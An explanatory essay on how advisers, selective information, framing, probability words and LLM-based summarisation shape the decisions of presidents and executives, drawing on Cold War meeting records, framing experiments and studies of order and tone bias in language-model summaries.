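A president who leaves diplomats out of the room therefore loses political information and some of the doubt that comes with it, but doesn't reliably lose the doves. George W. Bush's administration sidelined the State Department before invading Iraq in 2003, and it expected stability soon after Saddam Hussein fell. Schub suggests the two may be connected. The choice of who attends can steer a decision in this way even if no official wants a war.

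Schub counted the doubts advisers expressed without assessing what doubts they should have had. He also did not examine how their advice affected the president's decision.

### From advice to decisions

Jost, Kertzer, Schub and colleagues (2024) gathered records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 at which presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with advisers. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, and the rest were informal. The records contain 104,504 contributions from 1,134 people.

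The researchers measured how hawkish each person was, meaning how ready they were to see force as effective and appropriate. Judging this from the meetings would have been circular, since the measure was meant to explain what happened there. Instead, they used surveys that American foreign policy elites had answered during the Cold War, with fifteen questions on topics such as using force to contain communism. They fitted a statistical model of how the answers varied with sex, decade of birth, education, party, and military, combat and diplomatic background, then used it to estimate a score for everyone in the meetings from their biographies. They also adjusted for the parties' reversed positions in the early Cold War, when Democrats were more hawkish than Republicans.

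This method gives two people with the same background much the same score, however much they disagree. But random errors of this kind would normally make a real relationship look weaker, so they are unlikely to explain a strong one.

The meetings involved real discussion. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked advisers for information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings contained some disagreement. The replies depended on whom the presidents asked. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view, though each adviser could have been telling the truth. Words about diplomacy made up 0.45% of an average adviser's speech in a meeting. That share was 0.33 percentage points lower for the most hawkish adviser in an administration than for the least hawkish, a difference equal to 73% of the average.

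Advisers' recommendations also matched their hawkishness. In another sample of 425 meetings, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. On average, hawks did not counsel restraint, even though doing so might have given them more credibility.

Presidents made 950 substantive decisions about adversaries in these meetings, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. The main analysis models the number of conflictual decisions in a meeting as

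$$E[\text{decisions}]=\exp(a+bH+\text{controls})$$

where $H$ is the average hawkishness of the advisers, weighted by how much each of them spoke. Raising $H$ from its lowest to its highest value, with everything else fixed, more than tripled the expected number.

The tripling compares the most dovish group of advisers with the most hawkish, and few presidents replace one with the other. In the model, equal shifts along this range multiply the outcome by equal factors, so a tripling over the full range means an increase of about 12% for a shift of one-tenth of the range ($3^{0.1}\approx 1.12$). The 12% figure is a better guide to what replacing one or two advisers might do.

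The president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with his decisions. This doesn't show that presidents don't matter, because there were only eight of them and one unusual president could hide a real pattern. Still, it is some evidence against the view that advisers only help present decisions the leader has already made.

Advisers' leanings predicted their recommendations, but Schub found that their departments did not, because departments contain both hawks and doves. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state, but Alexander Haig and Cyrus Vance both ran the State Department, and Haig was much more hawkish than Vance. A leader who knows only an adviser's department can guess what the adviser will talk about, but not which way he leans.

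Some advisers also have more influence than others. SRH's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), the announcement of a talk by Schub, describes an analysis of advisers' recommendations in a random sample of meetings from the same period. Hawks had more influence, partly because others deferred to them. Advisers who prepared more for the meeting also had more influence, and they were mostly not the hawks. Experience and social connections did not add influence. Preparation is the part of an adviser's job that an LLM speeds up most, so AI may change whose advice prevails even if the leader never uses it. This is a guess, since the meetings took place decades before LLMs existed.

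### Did presidents pick the advice they wanted?

A president who already wants a confrontation may gather advisers who favour one. Their hawkishness would then predict his decision without affecting it. In *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, a review of recent research, Jost (2025) treats the way leaders select officials and the centralisation of decision-making as the two things that determine how officials gain influence.

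Jost, Kertzer and colleagues accounted for presidents' choice of advisers by comparing meetings under the same president, so the result cannot come from a contrast between one president's hawkish team and another's dovish one. They also found that only about 4% to 18% of the variation in hawkishness was between administrations. The figure would have been far higher if hawkish presidents had hired only hawks and dovish presidents only doves.

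Invitations are harder to account for, because a president can appoint advisers with mixed views and then invite only the hawks to a meeting. The researchers labelled the topic of every contribution and controlled for the agenda. They also controlled for recent military challenges to the United States, its national power, and the number, departments and experience of the people in the meeting.

They also ran a test that didn't use the meetings. It compared the average hawkishness of the National Security Council's principal members in each month with whether the United States was involved in military disputes. More hawkish principals again went with more conflict. In further checks, the main result held both during and outside international crises, and it generally held when the team dropped all decisions about the Soviet Union.

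None of this can rule out the possibility that a president changes his mind during his term. Suppose that news from Berlin convinces him in June that he has to be firm. He might then listen more to his hawks and also approve tougher measures. The controls would miss this change because the president and the agenda item are the same, and a count of disputes over the past five years barely moves. The monthly test doesn't depend on whom the president invites to meetings, but presidents also replace defence secretaries when their own policy hardens. Settling the matter would require assigning advisers to presidents at random, which presidents are unlikely to accept.

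Even if advisers did cause the decisions, the study can't separate the effects of selecting information, framing it and recommending a course of action. An adviser can do all three in one speech by leaving out a diplomatic opening, talking about threats and recommending a blockade. More conflict also doesn't mean the decisions were worse. A dovish group could have talked a president out of making a threat that he would have made after reading all the sources, and nobody knows what the president would have decided after reading them in any of the 950 cases.

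The researchers expect their result to hold less well where advisers fear punishment for disagreeing, can't reach the leader, or serve someone who won't listen. The comparison with Cold War presidents is therefore probably useful for a chief executive with an outspoken management team, but not for a founder who sacks people for arguing.

### Evidence from mayors and investors

Researchers can randomise what local leaders learn, though they can't randomise a president's advisers. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

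The mayors who received the information were chosen at random, so neither their politics nor their preferences in advisers can explain the difference. The result also implies that an aide who kept that research out of the mayor's brief would, on average, have made the letters 10 percentage points less likely, without saying anything false or even mentioning taxes.

The other main experiment showed that mayors and municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued studies with large samples more, but on average didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. So these officials considered the strength of the evidence when they could see it, but a one-line summary tends to leave that information out.

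Mayors are executives with authority over budgets and staff, so this is some of the most relevant causal evidence available. But reminder letters are cheap, and few mayors have a political stake in opposing them. Information would probably influence a leader less on a merger or a war, where she has already formed a view and other people are pressing theirs.

The mayors had no particular reason to distrust what they heard, but investors have reason to distrust stock analysts, who tend to rate shares too favourably, particularly when their own bank helped the company to sell those shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to see which investors allowed for this bias, comparing large trades, which mostly come from professional investors, with small ones.

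| Analyst's rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No reaction |

Large traders, the professionals, read each rating as one step lower than stated, and they discounted it further when the analyst's bank had a stake in the company's share sale. Small traders took the ratings literally.

This supports the view that experienced executives can see through a biased brief, but investors have an easier task. The conflict of interest is public and the bias always runs in the same direction. Professional investors also see the same few ratings applied to thousands of shares, and can soon check each one against the market price. Executives make only a few large decisions, and the feedback they get is slow and hard to interpret.

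Presidents knew which of their advisers were hawks, but they seem to have made only partial allowance for this when weighing advice, if they made any. If they had fully allowed for it, the mix of advisers in the room should have mattered less to their decisions than Jost, Kertzer and colleagues found, assuming the relationship is causal.

### When the leader's wishes shape the brief

Leaders influence their advisers too, sometimes without giving an order. The Straits Times' *Little lily pads* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that some American intelligence analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear political retaliation. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters this anonymously, without saying which subjects the analysts avoid. The White House did not respond to a request for comment.

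Accounts from three unnamed people cannot show how common the practice is. The report has stronger evidence about procedure. Officials said that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the country's 18 intelligence agencies, and that the council has since produced assessments more slowly. Five current and former officials said that none of those assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's process, and an official at the office that houses the council said that output was close to its historical level.

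If analysts are holding back, the president would find it hard to tell. Suppose twelve analysts study whether a military strike would work, and they split six to six. If half the doubters decide not to write anything, he sees six reports in favour and three against. Every report is honest, but he can't tell from them that three more analysts had doubts.

A three-point summary above the same article, labelled "AI generated", does something similar on a small scale. It mentions the feud between the agencies and the slower flow of reports but omits the analysts' fear of retaliation and the agencies' denials. It also blames the feud for a brief halt in reports to Congress, whereas the article links the halt to accusations that lawmakers had leaked to the press. An official who read only the summary would not learn about the article's most serious allegation.

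Schub argues that the power to punish advisers can be useful, because officials keep their parochial interests in check during a crisis if the president can monitor and dismiss them. Kennedy, for example, dismissed CIA officials after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. But Schub says the punishment must not be so severe that advisers stop talking. Former members of Saddam Hussein's government have indicated that nobody dared to challenge his view of events before the 2003 war.

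What advisers tell a leader depends largely on what the leader punishes. Officials who could lose their jobs for being wrong have a reason to check their work, but if they could be fired for unwelcome advice, they have a reason to find out what the leader thinks before they start. People who forward an AI tool's output face the same risks, and they can run the tool several times and pass on the version that will cause the least trouble.

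### Experience and shared information

In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) compares the American decisions to fight Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Many of the same officials advised both presidents, but George H. W. Bush had a long background in foreign policy and his son had very little. Saunders argues that a leader's experience matters in three ways. It affects how well he can monitor his advisers. It affects how credibly he can delegate to them, and therefore how much information they gather and what kind. It also affects whether he can get varied advice and how strongly he prefers plans that look certain. She concludes that the younger Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse, and that a seasoned team couldn't make up for it.

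Two wars are a small sample, and they differed in more than who was president. In 1991 Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and the United States had a much narrower aim. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues tested a version of the argument on their sample of Cold War meetings and found that hawkish advisers influenced decisions about as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones.

Both findings could be right. An experienced president may be better at catching a bad estimate or noticing a missing option, yet still absorb the general outlook of the people around him.

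Rules about who can tell what to whom may be more dependable than a leader's judgement. Jost, who also led the study of presidential meetings, has compared these rules across 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. In what he calls integrated institutions, officials can reach the leader and can see and challenge each other's information. In siloed institutions, officials can reach the leader but not each other, so their reports arrive unchecked. In fragmented institutions, most officials have no access to the leader, and over time they have less reason to gather information.

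By Jost's count, states that started an international crisis after the Second World War failed to achieve their goals more than half the time. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than the others to start a crisis and fail. The mechanism resembles the competition between senders in economic theory, but here a rival who can see the other side's evidence can also point out what is missing from the brief.

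China allows a comparison within one country. Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* covers 1949 to 2012 and finds that such institutions help explain most of the country's miscalculations in crises. In 1962 Mao Zedong still had integrated institutions, and his government handled a confrontation involving the United States and Taiwan without serious misjudgements. By 1969 he distrusted the party's bureaucracy and had cut himself off from much of it. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting it to ease tensions. Chinese diplomats privately doubted that the Soviet threat was as grave as he believed, but their doubts did not reach him in any form he could use.

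Leaders choose these arrangements, so selection may again bias the comparison. Jost finds that leaders prefer integrated institutions when they think well-informed officials pose no political threat. A leader who feels secure may also be calmer and less tempted by a risky war, which would make his institutions look better than they are. The leader's personality is a less likely explanation, because nearly two in five leaders changed their country's institutions from one type to another, and most of them had already been in office for years.

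An AI system could make an organisation more integrated or less. If it can search every department's files and show the evidence to all of them, it makes it easier for departments to share information, which integrated institutions depend on. If the leader consults it alone, she may decide she no longer needs the departments, and nobody who knows the subject will see the answer before she acts on it. Jost's account suggests that consulting it alone will appeal most to leaders who distrust their own officials.

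## How wording and expressions of probability move experienced decision-makers

Experiments can show how much an adviser's wording matters on its own, which the records of presidents' meetings can't, because researchers can give two groups the same facts in different words and compare what they choose. The table shows five ways the wording of a brief on the acquisition could differ.

| Kind of framing | One version | Another version |
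|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording of risky options | Selling a division will save 200 of the 600 jobs | Selling a division will cost 400 of the 600 jobs |
| Positive or negative wording of one attribute | The target kept 80% of its customers | The target lost 20% of its customers |
| Order | The customer survey comes first, the lawsuit last | The lawsuit comes first, the customer survey last |
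| Reference point | Profit is $5 million above last year's | Profit is $5 million below plan |
| Label | Continue our policy of growing by acquisition | Begin a new round of acquisitions |

Gain or loss wording matters most when at least one option is a gamble, because it changes how much risk people will take. Wording an attribute positively or negatively makes the company look better or worse even when no option is a gamble. Choosing a reference point is partly a form of selection, since the writer decides which comparison the chief executive sees. None of the experiments on officials and politicians described below varied the order of the facts, so they do not show how much order matters to them.

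### The disease problem

The best-known test of gain and loss wording is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Only 28% of this group chose the gamble.

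Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme. Read in the obvious way, both versions describe the same programmes, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational person's preference shouldn't reverse when only the frame changes.

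Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Square roots are a simple stand-in for this. When people count the lives saved, the certain programme looks better:

$$\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1\;>\;\tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600}\approx 8.2$$

When they count the deaths, the gamble looks less bad:

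$$-\sqrt{400}=-20\;<\;-\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600}\approx -16.3$$

The word "saved" invites readers to start from a world in which everyone dies, and "die" from one in which everyone lives.

The 50-point gap is the difference between the two wordings, not how far either one steered people from the full-source benchmark. If half of these people would have gambled after reading both versions, the "saved" wording steered them 22 points away from the gamble and the "die" wording steered them 28 points towards it.

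### Whether seniority protects

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a version of the problem to staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. They invited random samples from the staff lists, and 2,591 of the 2,878 participants answered this question. It concerned a disease that would infect 12,000 people. The survey period overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so the question was close to the participants' work.

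Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the problem to members of parliament and samples of citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The table combines these results with the original ones, using the estimates in their supporting materials.

| Who chose | Gambled after "saved" | Gambled after "die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
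| 2,591 aid staff | 22% | 65% | 43 points |
| 154 members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The effect therefore also appears among people who make or prepare public decisions for a living, at about four-fifths of its original size. The gap among the aid staff remained after adjusting for salary grade, training in economics and work on health, although that doesn't test whether it was smaller in the highest grades. Most of these staff write advice for somebody else. If a report's wording changes which treatment an official recommends, the minister may see only the recommendation and not the wording that might have made her suspicious.

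The legislators are closer to executives, since they vote on policy themselves. The gap was 42 points among the 82 Belgians and 45 among the 43 Canadians, but only 16 among the 29 Israelis, where it wasn't statistically significant. The Israeli sample is too small to distinguish between no effect and one as large as the Belgians'.

Discussion didn't reduce the effect of wording either. At a staff retreat, Banuri and colleagues gave the problem to 81 of the British ministry's economists, first alone and later in pairs. Alone, the economists were about 17 percentage points more likely to gamble after reading the loss wording. That gap was much smaller than in the main survey, though with about 40 people per version, the margin of error is about 21 points. The gap grew slightly when they discussed the problem in pairs. Both partners had read the same wording, so neither could point out the other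 version.

Other experiments suggest that wording affects politicians somewhat less than other people. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2016) tested members of the Dutch parliament on choices with real payments and on hypothetical political choices. The politicians departed from the standard theory of rational choice as prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Similarly, the politicians in *How politicians make decisions under risk* avoided risk less than students when they stood to gain and sought it less when they stood to lose. Both differences would make politicians' choices depend less on whether the options are worded as gains or losses.

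Linde and Vis also asked what politicians treat as their reference point when a decision affects both policy and votes, and found that votes mattered more. A minister might therefore see a hospital closure as a loss when the brief mentions marginal seats and as a saving when it mentions the budget. It is unclear whether a chief executive's reference point would be the share price, last year's profit or her promise to the board.

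Broader comparisons mostly find that elites and ordinary people make similar judgements. "A League of Their Own?" (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022) compares 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students and finds that the two groups make judgements in largely the same way. Vis and Stolwijk also describe a meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer, who pooled experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. The effects usually didn't differ significantly in size between the two groups. However, samples of elites tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate difference.

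Experience may shrink the effect, but an executive would be unwise to count on it. The experiments probably overstate the risk in one respect, because participants couldn't ask questions. A chief executive who reads that a plan will save 200 jobs can ask how many it will lose, and then see both versions.

### Labels and starting points

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether a label changes how people read numbers. They showed staff a table of study results and asked which of two conclusions the data supported. The figures were identical for everyone, but some staff were told the study was about a cream for skin rashes and others that it was about raising the minimum wage.

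The largest number in the table suggested the wrong answer. In a hypothetical version, 200 patients improve with a cream and 100 get worse, while 100 improve without it and 20 get worse. The largest number is for patients who used the cream and improved, but only 67% of users improved, against 83% of the others. In the real experiment, 65% of staff chose the right answer when the table was labelled as being about skin cream. When it was labelled as being about the minimum wage, 45% did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

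Their political views explain part of this. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage lowered the incomes of the poor, the strongest supporters of equality were about six points less likely than people with neutral views to read the table correctly. When the data showed the opposite, the strongest supporters of income differences were about seven points less likely to read it correctly. Neither pattern appeared with the skin cream. The comparison is imperfect because the cream study was a medical experiment, while the minimum wage study compared places that had chosen whether to raise it. Still, the question had a correct answer, so these were mistakes rather than differences of opinion. Accuracy rose by 12% when the economists at the retreat worked in pairs, though they were also seeing the table for the second time.

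Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were more attached than citizens to a policy labeled as the status quo. An intermediary may therefore gain some support for an option by writing "continue" where "begin" would be equally accurate.

Sheffer and colleagues' evidence on past losses is less convincing. They asked 382 legislators whether to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had failed to recover its costs. Officials projected that the extra money would recover the shortfall and pay for itself. Sheffer and colleagues found that 84% of legislators agreed, compared with 71% of citizens, and take this as a stronger tendency to keep funding a programme because of money already lost. But anyone who believed the projection had good reason to agree. And if past losses were driving the answer, a bigger loss should have raised support. Instead, 81% agreed after a loss of $200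 million and 86% after one of $50 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Most briefs for executives contain judgements about how likely something is, often expressed in words. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) traces the controversy over this practice to 1964, when Sherman Kent of the CIA wrote about what he called "words of estimative probability". It gives the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who told President Obama in 2009 that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". A plan with a 20% chance of success offers the best prospect if every other plan has a 10% chance, but it may still not be worth carrying out.

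American intelligence agencies have tried to standardise the words they use for probability. A guide in the 2007 National Intelligence Estimates has a seven-term scale from "remote" to "almost certainly". Under a 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, "very likely" can mean a probability as low as 80%. The Defense Intelligence Agency's guidance from the same year has 34 terms and tells analysts not to use percentages for likelihood. It puts "possible" in the same category as "unable to assess", although an executive might take "possible" as a warning and "unable to assess" as an admission that the analyst doesn't know.

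The search for Osama bin Laden shows how a scale's boundaries can put close estimates under different words. Before the 2011 raid, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If the seven steps of the 2007 scale are equal, as Friedman and colleagues assume, 60% is "likely", 55% is "even chance" and 40% is "unlikely". A president given only one of these words could not have told how close the estimate was to the next category.

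Readers also interpret probability words in their own ways. For each word, the table compares the percentage that Friedman and colleagues used in their experiments, which was the one nearest the middle of the word's step, with the average meaning people gave the word in earlier surveys that Mosteller and Youtz reviewed in 1990.

| Word | Middle of its step on the scale | What readers took it to mean, on average |
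|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| Likely | 65% | 69% |
| Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 20% | 8% |

The two columns roughly match for high probabilities but differ for low ones. An analyst who follows the scale and writes that a lawsuit is "unlikely" to succeed may mean about a one-in-three chance, while the chief executive takes it to mean one in six. Briefs often describe risks as unlikely, so a writer who follows the official scale could make a plan sound safer than he believes it is.

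These are averages, and individual readers differ. A better scale can reduce the confusion. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about what people take each term to mean. Readers understood these scales better than the ones then used by the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

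### Replacing the words with numbers

Many intelligence professionals resist stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to act on it. Friedman and colleagues tested this concern on students at two American military colleges, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and officers of equivalent rank, along with civilians from national security agencies. These students are experienced managers, and some will become senior leaders, but they don't yet make decisions such as whether to launch a raid.

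At the National War College, 208 experienced decision-makers read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to support local forces against insurgents. Some read the chances in words and others in percentages, and each mission had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. Overall support was 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale among those who read percentages, which was not a significant difference. Of the nine combinations of mission and version, only the neutral hostage rescue showed a significant difference, with support 0.9 points lower among those who read percentages. One such result in nine tests could easily be due to chance.

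But when the researchers gave the same scenario to 199 students at Air University, support fell again, from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, and willingness to wait for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers also reduced support, by about half a point across all the scenarios. So numbers didn't produce the feared rush to action in any group, though the evidence that they make officers more cautious comes from a single scenario.

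Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. One possibility is arithmetic. In the neutral version, the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound and, if they were, it was "very likely" that the soldiers could bring them out alive. In percentages, the chance of finding and rescuing them is

$$0.65\times 0.80=52\%$$

One possible explanation is that readers can't multiply "likely" by "very likely", so two encouraging phrases may make the whole plan seem encouraging. Another is that the numbers conveyed a higher risk than the words did. One version called the mission "unlikely" to hurt civilians, while the other gave a 35% chance, more than double what people usually take "unlikely" to mean. The officers who read words also saw the seven-step scale, but they may not have treated its steps as equal. If either explanation is right, the words made the raid look better than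 the analysts' estimates justified.

Asking people to estimate probabilities in numbers can make their estimates less accurate. The War College students also answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either a percentage or one of the seven words. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by its squared error, so giving something false a 90% probability scored 0.81, while giving it 70% scored 0.49. Those who used percentages scored 14% worse on average because their estimates were closer to certainty. Weaker forecasters accounted for nearly all of this gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half of the group.

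Intermediaries may therefore overstate what they know when they have to give numbers, and executives may misread probabilities expressed in words. Overstatement looks easier to fix. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found, in a study of 1,894 national security officials, that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty.

### When an AI tool simplifies the text

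An LLM that rewrites a technical report in plain English changes the wording of almost every sentence and may also change the tone. In *Shaping Choices* (2025), a short conference paper, Jang, Macedo Salas and McLaughlin tested whether simplification and framing work together. Each of the 274 participants, all undergraduates at a university in the southern United States, read about one of two military operations that might kill civilians, either a strike on a wanted man or the clearing of explosives from a village. Half read only military jargon, and the others also got an AI tool's simplified version. The text then described the operation as having either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure.

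Students rated the operation as more desirable when the text mentioned success (6.4 on average) than when it mentioned failure (5.9), and more desirable after reading the simplified text (6.5) than after reading the jargon (5.7). So simplification, which most people would consider neutral, changed the ratings at least as much as deliberately favourable wording did. Neither simplification nor favourable wording changed how many students chose to take military action.

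The researchers had predicted that a positive frame in simplified language would be the most persuasive combination. It may well have had the highest average rating, since the positive frame and the simplified language each raised ratings, but they report no sign that simplification strengthened the framing effect. With about 34 students in each of the eight groups, they could have missed a modest interaction.

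It is also unclear why the simplified text appealed more. The students who received it had read the jargon too, so they had seen the case for the operation twice. They didn't understand it measurably better, and they reported a heavier workload, although the paper concludes that AI translation can reduce effort and improve comprehension. Undergraduates with no military background also have more to gain from plain English than a general would. The finding to retest on executives is that the simplified text improved opinions of the operation without changing decisions, because a brief with that effect does less harm than the ratings alone suggest.

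Framing can also change how far people rely on an AI tool. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, an earlier experiment with an AI helper, some participants trusted the helper too much and made worse choices as a result, particularly when the task was framed in terms of losses. An executive who is trying to avert a loss may therefore be less inclined to check an AI tool's advice.

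### When it makes sense to respond to wording

The two versions in these experiments often convey different information. The usual interpretation, that people who respond to a frame are making an error, assumes they convey the same information.

In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" could mean that exactly 200 people will live or that at least 200 will. Readers who also take "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400" would have a good reason to reverse their choices, because under the "at least" reading the certain programme really is better in the first version and worse in the second. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own version, in which the gain wording never states that everyone who catches the disease and isn't saved will die. They argue that people who noticed this would have gambled more, which would have made the gap smaller than it was.

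A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence. Suppose the chief executive reads that the target kept 80% of its customers, but she doesn't know what is normal in that industry. She thinks it equally likely that 80% is above or below the norm. Her analyst writes "kept 80%" about four out of five companies that beat the norm and "lost 20%" about four out of five that fall short of it. When she reads "kept", the chance that the target beats the norm is

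$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=80\%$$

She has learned something true that isn't in the sentence. If this makes her keener on the deal, she is responding sensibly to her analyst's judgement.

This defence works only if the wording depends on the facts. In an experiment the wording is chosen at random, so participants who treat it as a hint are misapplying a habit that serves them well with colleagues. The defence also does not explain every result. The aid staff who misread the minimum wage table had all the figures they needed, and no hint in the label could have changed what they showed.

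With an LLM, the chief executive doesn't know whether the wording is a hint. The model may write "kept 80%" because the target compares well with its rivals, or because the target's own press release was the first document in the file. In the second case, the wording carries no information about the norm, and the company's chance of beating it is still 50%. If she reads the sentence as she would read her analyst's, a habit that has served her well for years, she will be 30 points too confident.

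## What language models drop and reword when they condense material

An LLM that writes a brief from a large file usually receives only part of the file. Other software picks that part, so a lawsuit may be missing from the chief executive's brief because that software left it out of the model's input.

### From a file to a page

Suppose the file on the target company has 600 documents, with 40 points relevant to the decision scattered among them. Most systems turn such a file into a brief in four steps.

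The first is retrieval. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the request in the same way and keeps the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the request's list and $p$ is the passage's, and a value of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. This similarity doesn't measure importance, so a search can return unimportant passages and miss important ones. If the chief executive asks how loyal the customers are, the search will find the customer surveys but may miss an engineer's email about a fault that will drive customers away next year. In this example the search finds 36 of the 40 points.

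The system then ranks what it found, sometimes by having a model compare passages, and the order in which the model sees them can affect the result. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of items to compare. The choice depended on the order of the items in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Prompts designed to remove the bias made almost no difference. Running each comparison in both orders would at least expose the bias, but it would double the number of comparisons. Suppose 27 points remain after the ranking.

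In the third step, the model reads the material. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it doesn't use all of that text equally well. Studies reviewed by Alessa and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when the relevant document came early or late in the input. If the file is too long for the window, the software may summarise it in chunks and then summarise the summaries. The final summary is then based on conclusions without their evidence, which is uncertainty absorption within a single tool. Suppose 24 points remain after this step.

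Finally, the model generates the brief one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the likeliest choice, so two runs on the same file can produce different briefs. The page has room for eight points. Coverage, the share of decision-relevant points that appear in the brief, is then

$$\frac{36}{40}\times\frac{27}{36}\times\frac{24}{27}\times\frac{8}{24}=\frac{8}{40}=20\%$$

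These numbers are invented, and 20% could be enough if the eight points are the right ones. But 13 of the 40 points never reached the model, so no instruction about how to write the brief could have kept them in.

### How often the tone changes

Alessa and colleagues tested the writing step on texts short enough for a model to take in whole. They used 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Four models summarised each text, and a fifth, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction is the share of the $n$ texts whose label changed:

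$$\text{framing-change fraction}=\frac{\text{number of texts with }L_{\text{summary}}\neq L_{\text{original}}}{n}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the original's label and $L_{\text{summary}}$ is the summary's.

A second measure looks for summaries that lean on the beginning of the source. The researchers cut each source into three equal parts and computed the summary's cosine similarity to each part. The primacy score is the share of summaries whose similarity to the beginning, $s_b$, exceeds their similarity to the middle, $s_m$, by more than 0.05:

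$$\text{primacy score}=\frac{\text{number of texts with }s_b>s_m+0.05}{n}$$

| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The headline figure of 21.86% is the simple average of the eight rates of tone change. Without Phi-3-mini, a small model, it would be 19%. Tone reversed between positive and negative in only 4% of Phi-3-mini's reviews, under 3% of the other models' reviews and under 1% of interviews. Nearly all the changes were into or out of neutral, where the right label is often debatable. In one of the study's examples, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and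 its summary negative. The summary mentions the return but drops some of the praise, though the review itself could equally have been labelled negative.

The primacy scores, which average 5.94%, are hard to interpret. An interviewer often introduces the main subject at the start, so a good summary might well resemble the beginning. The study has no human summaries for comparison, and it doesn't count the summaries that lean towards the middle.

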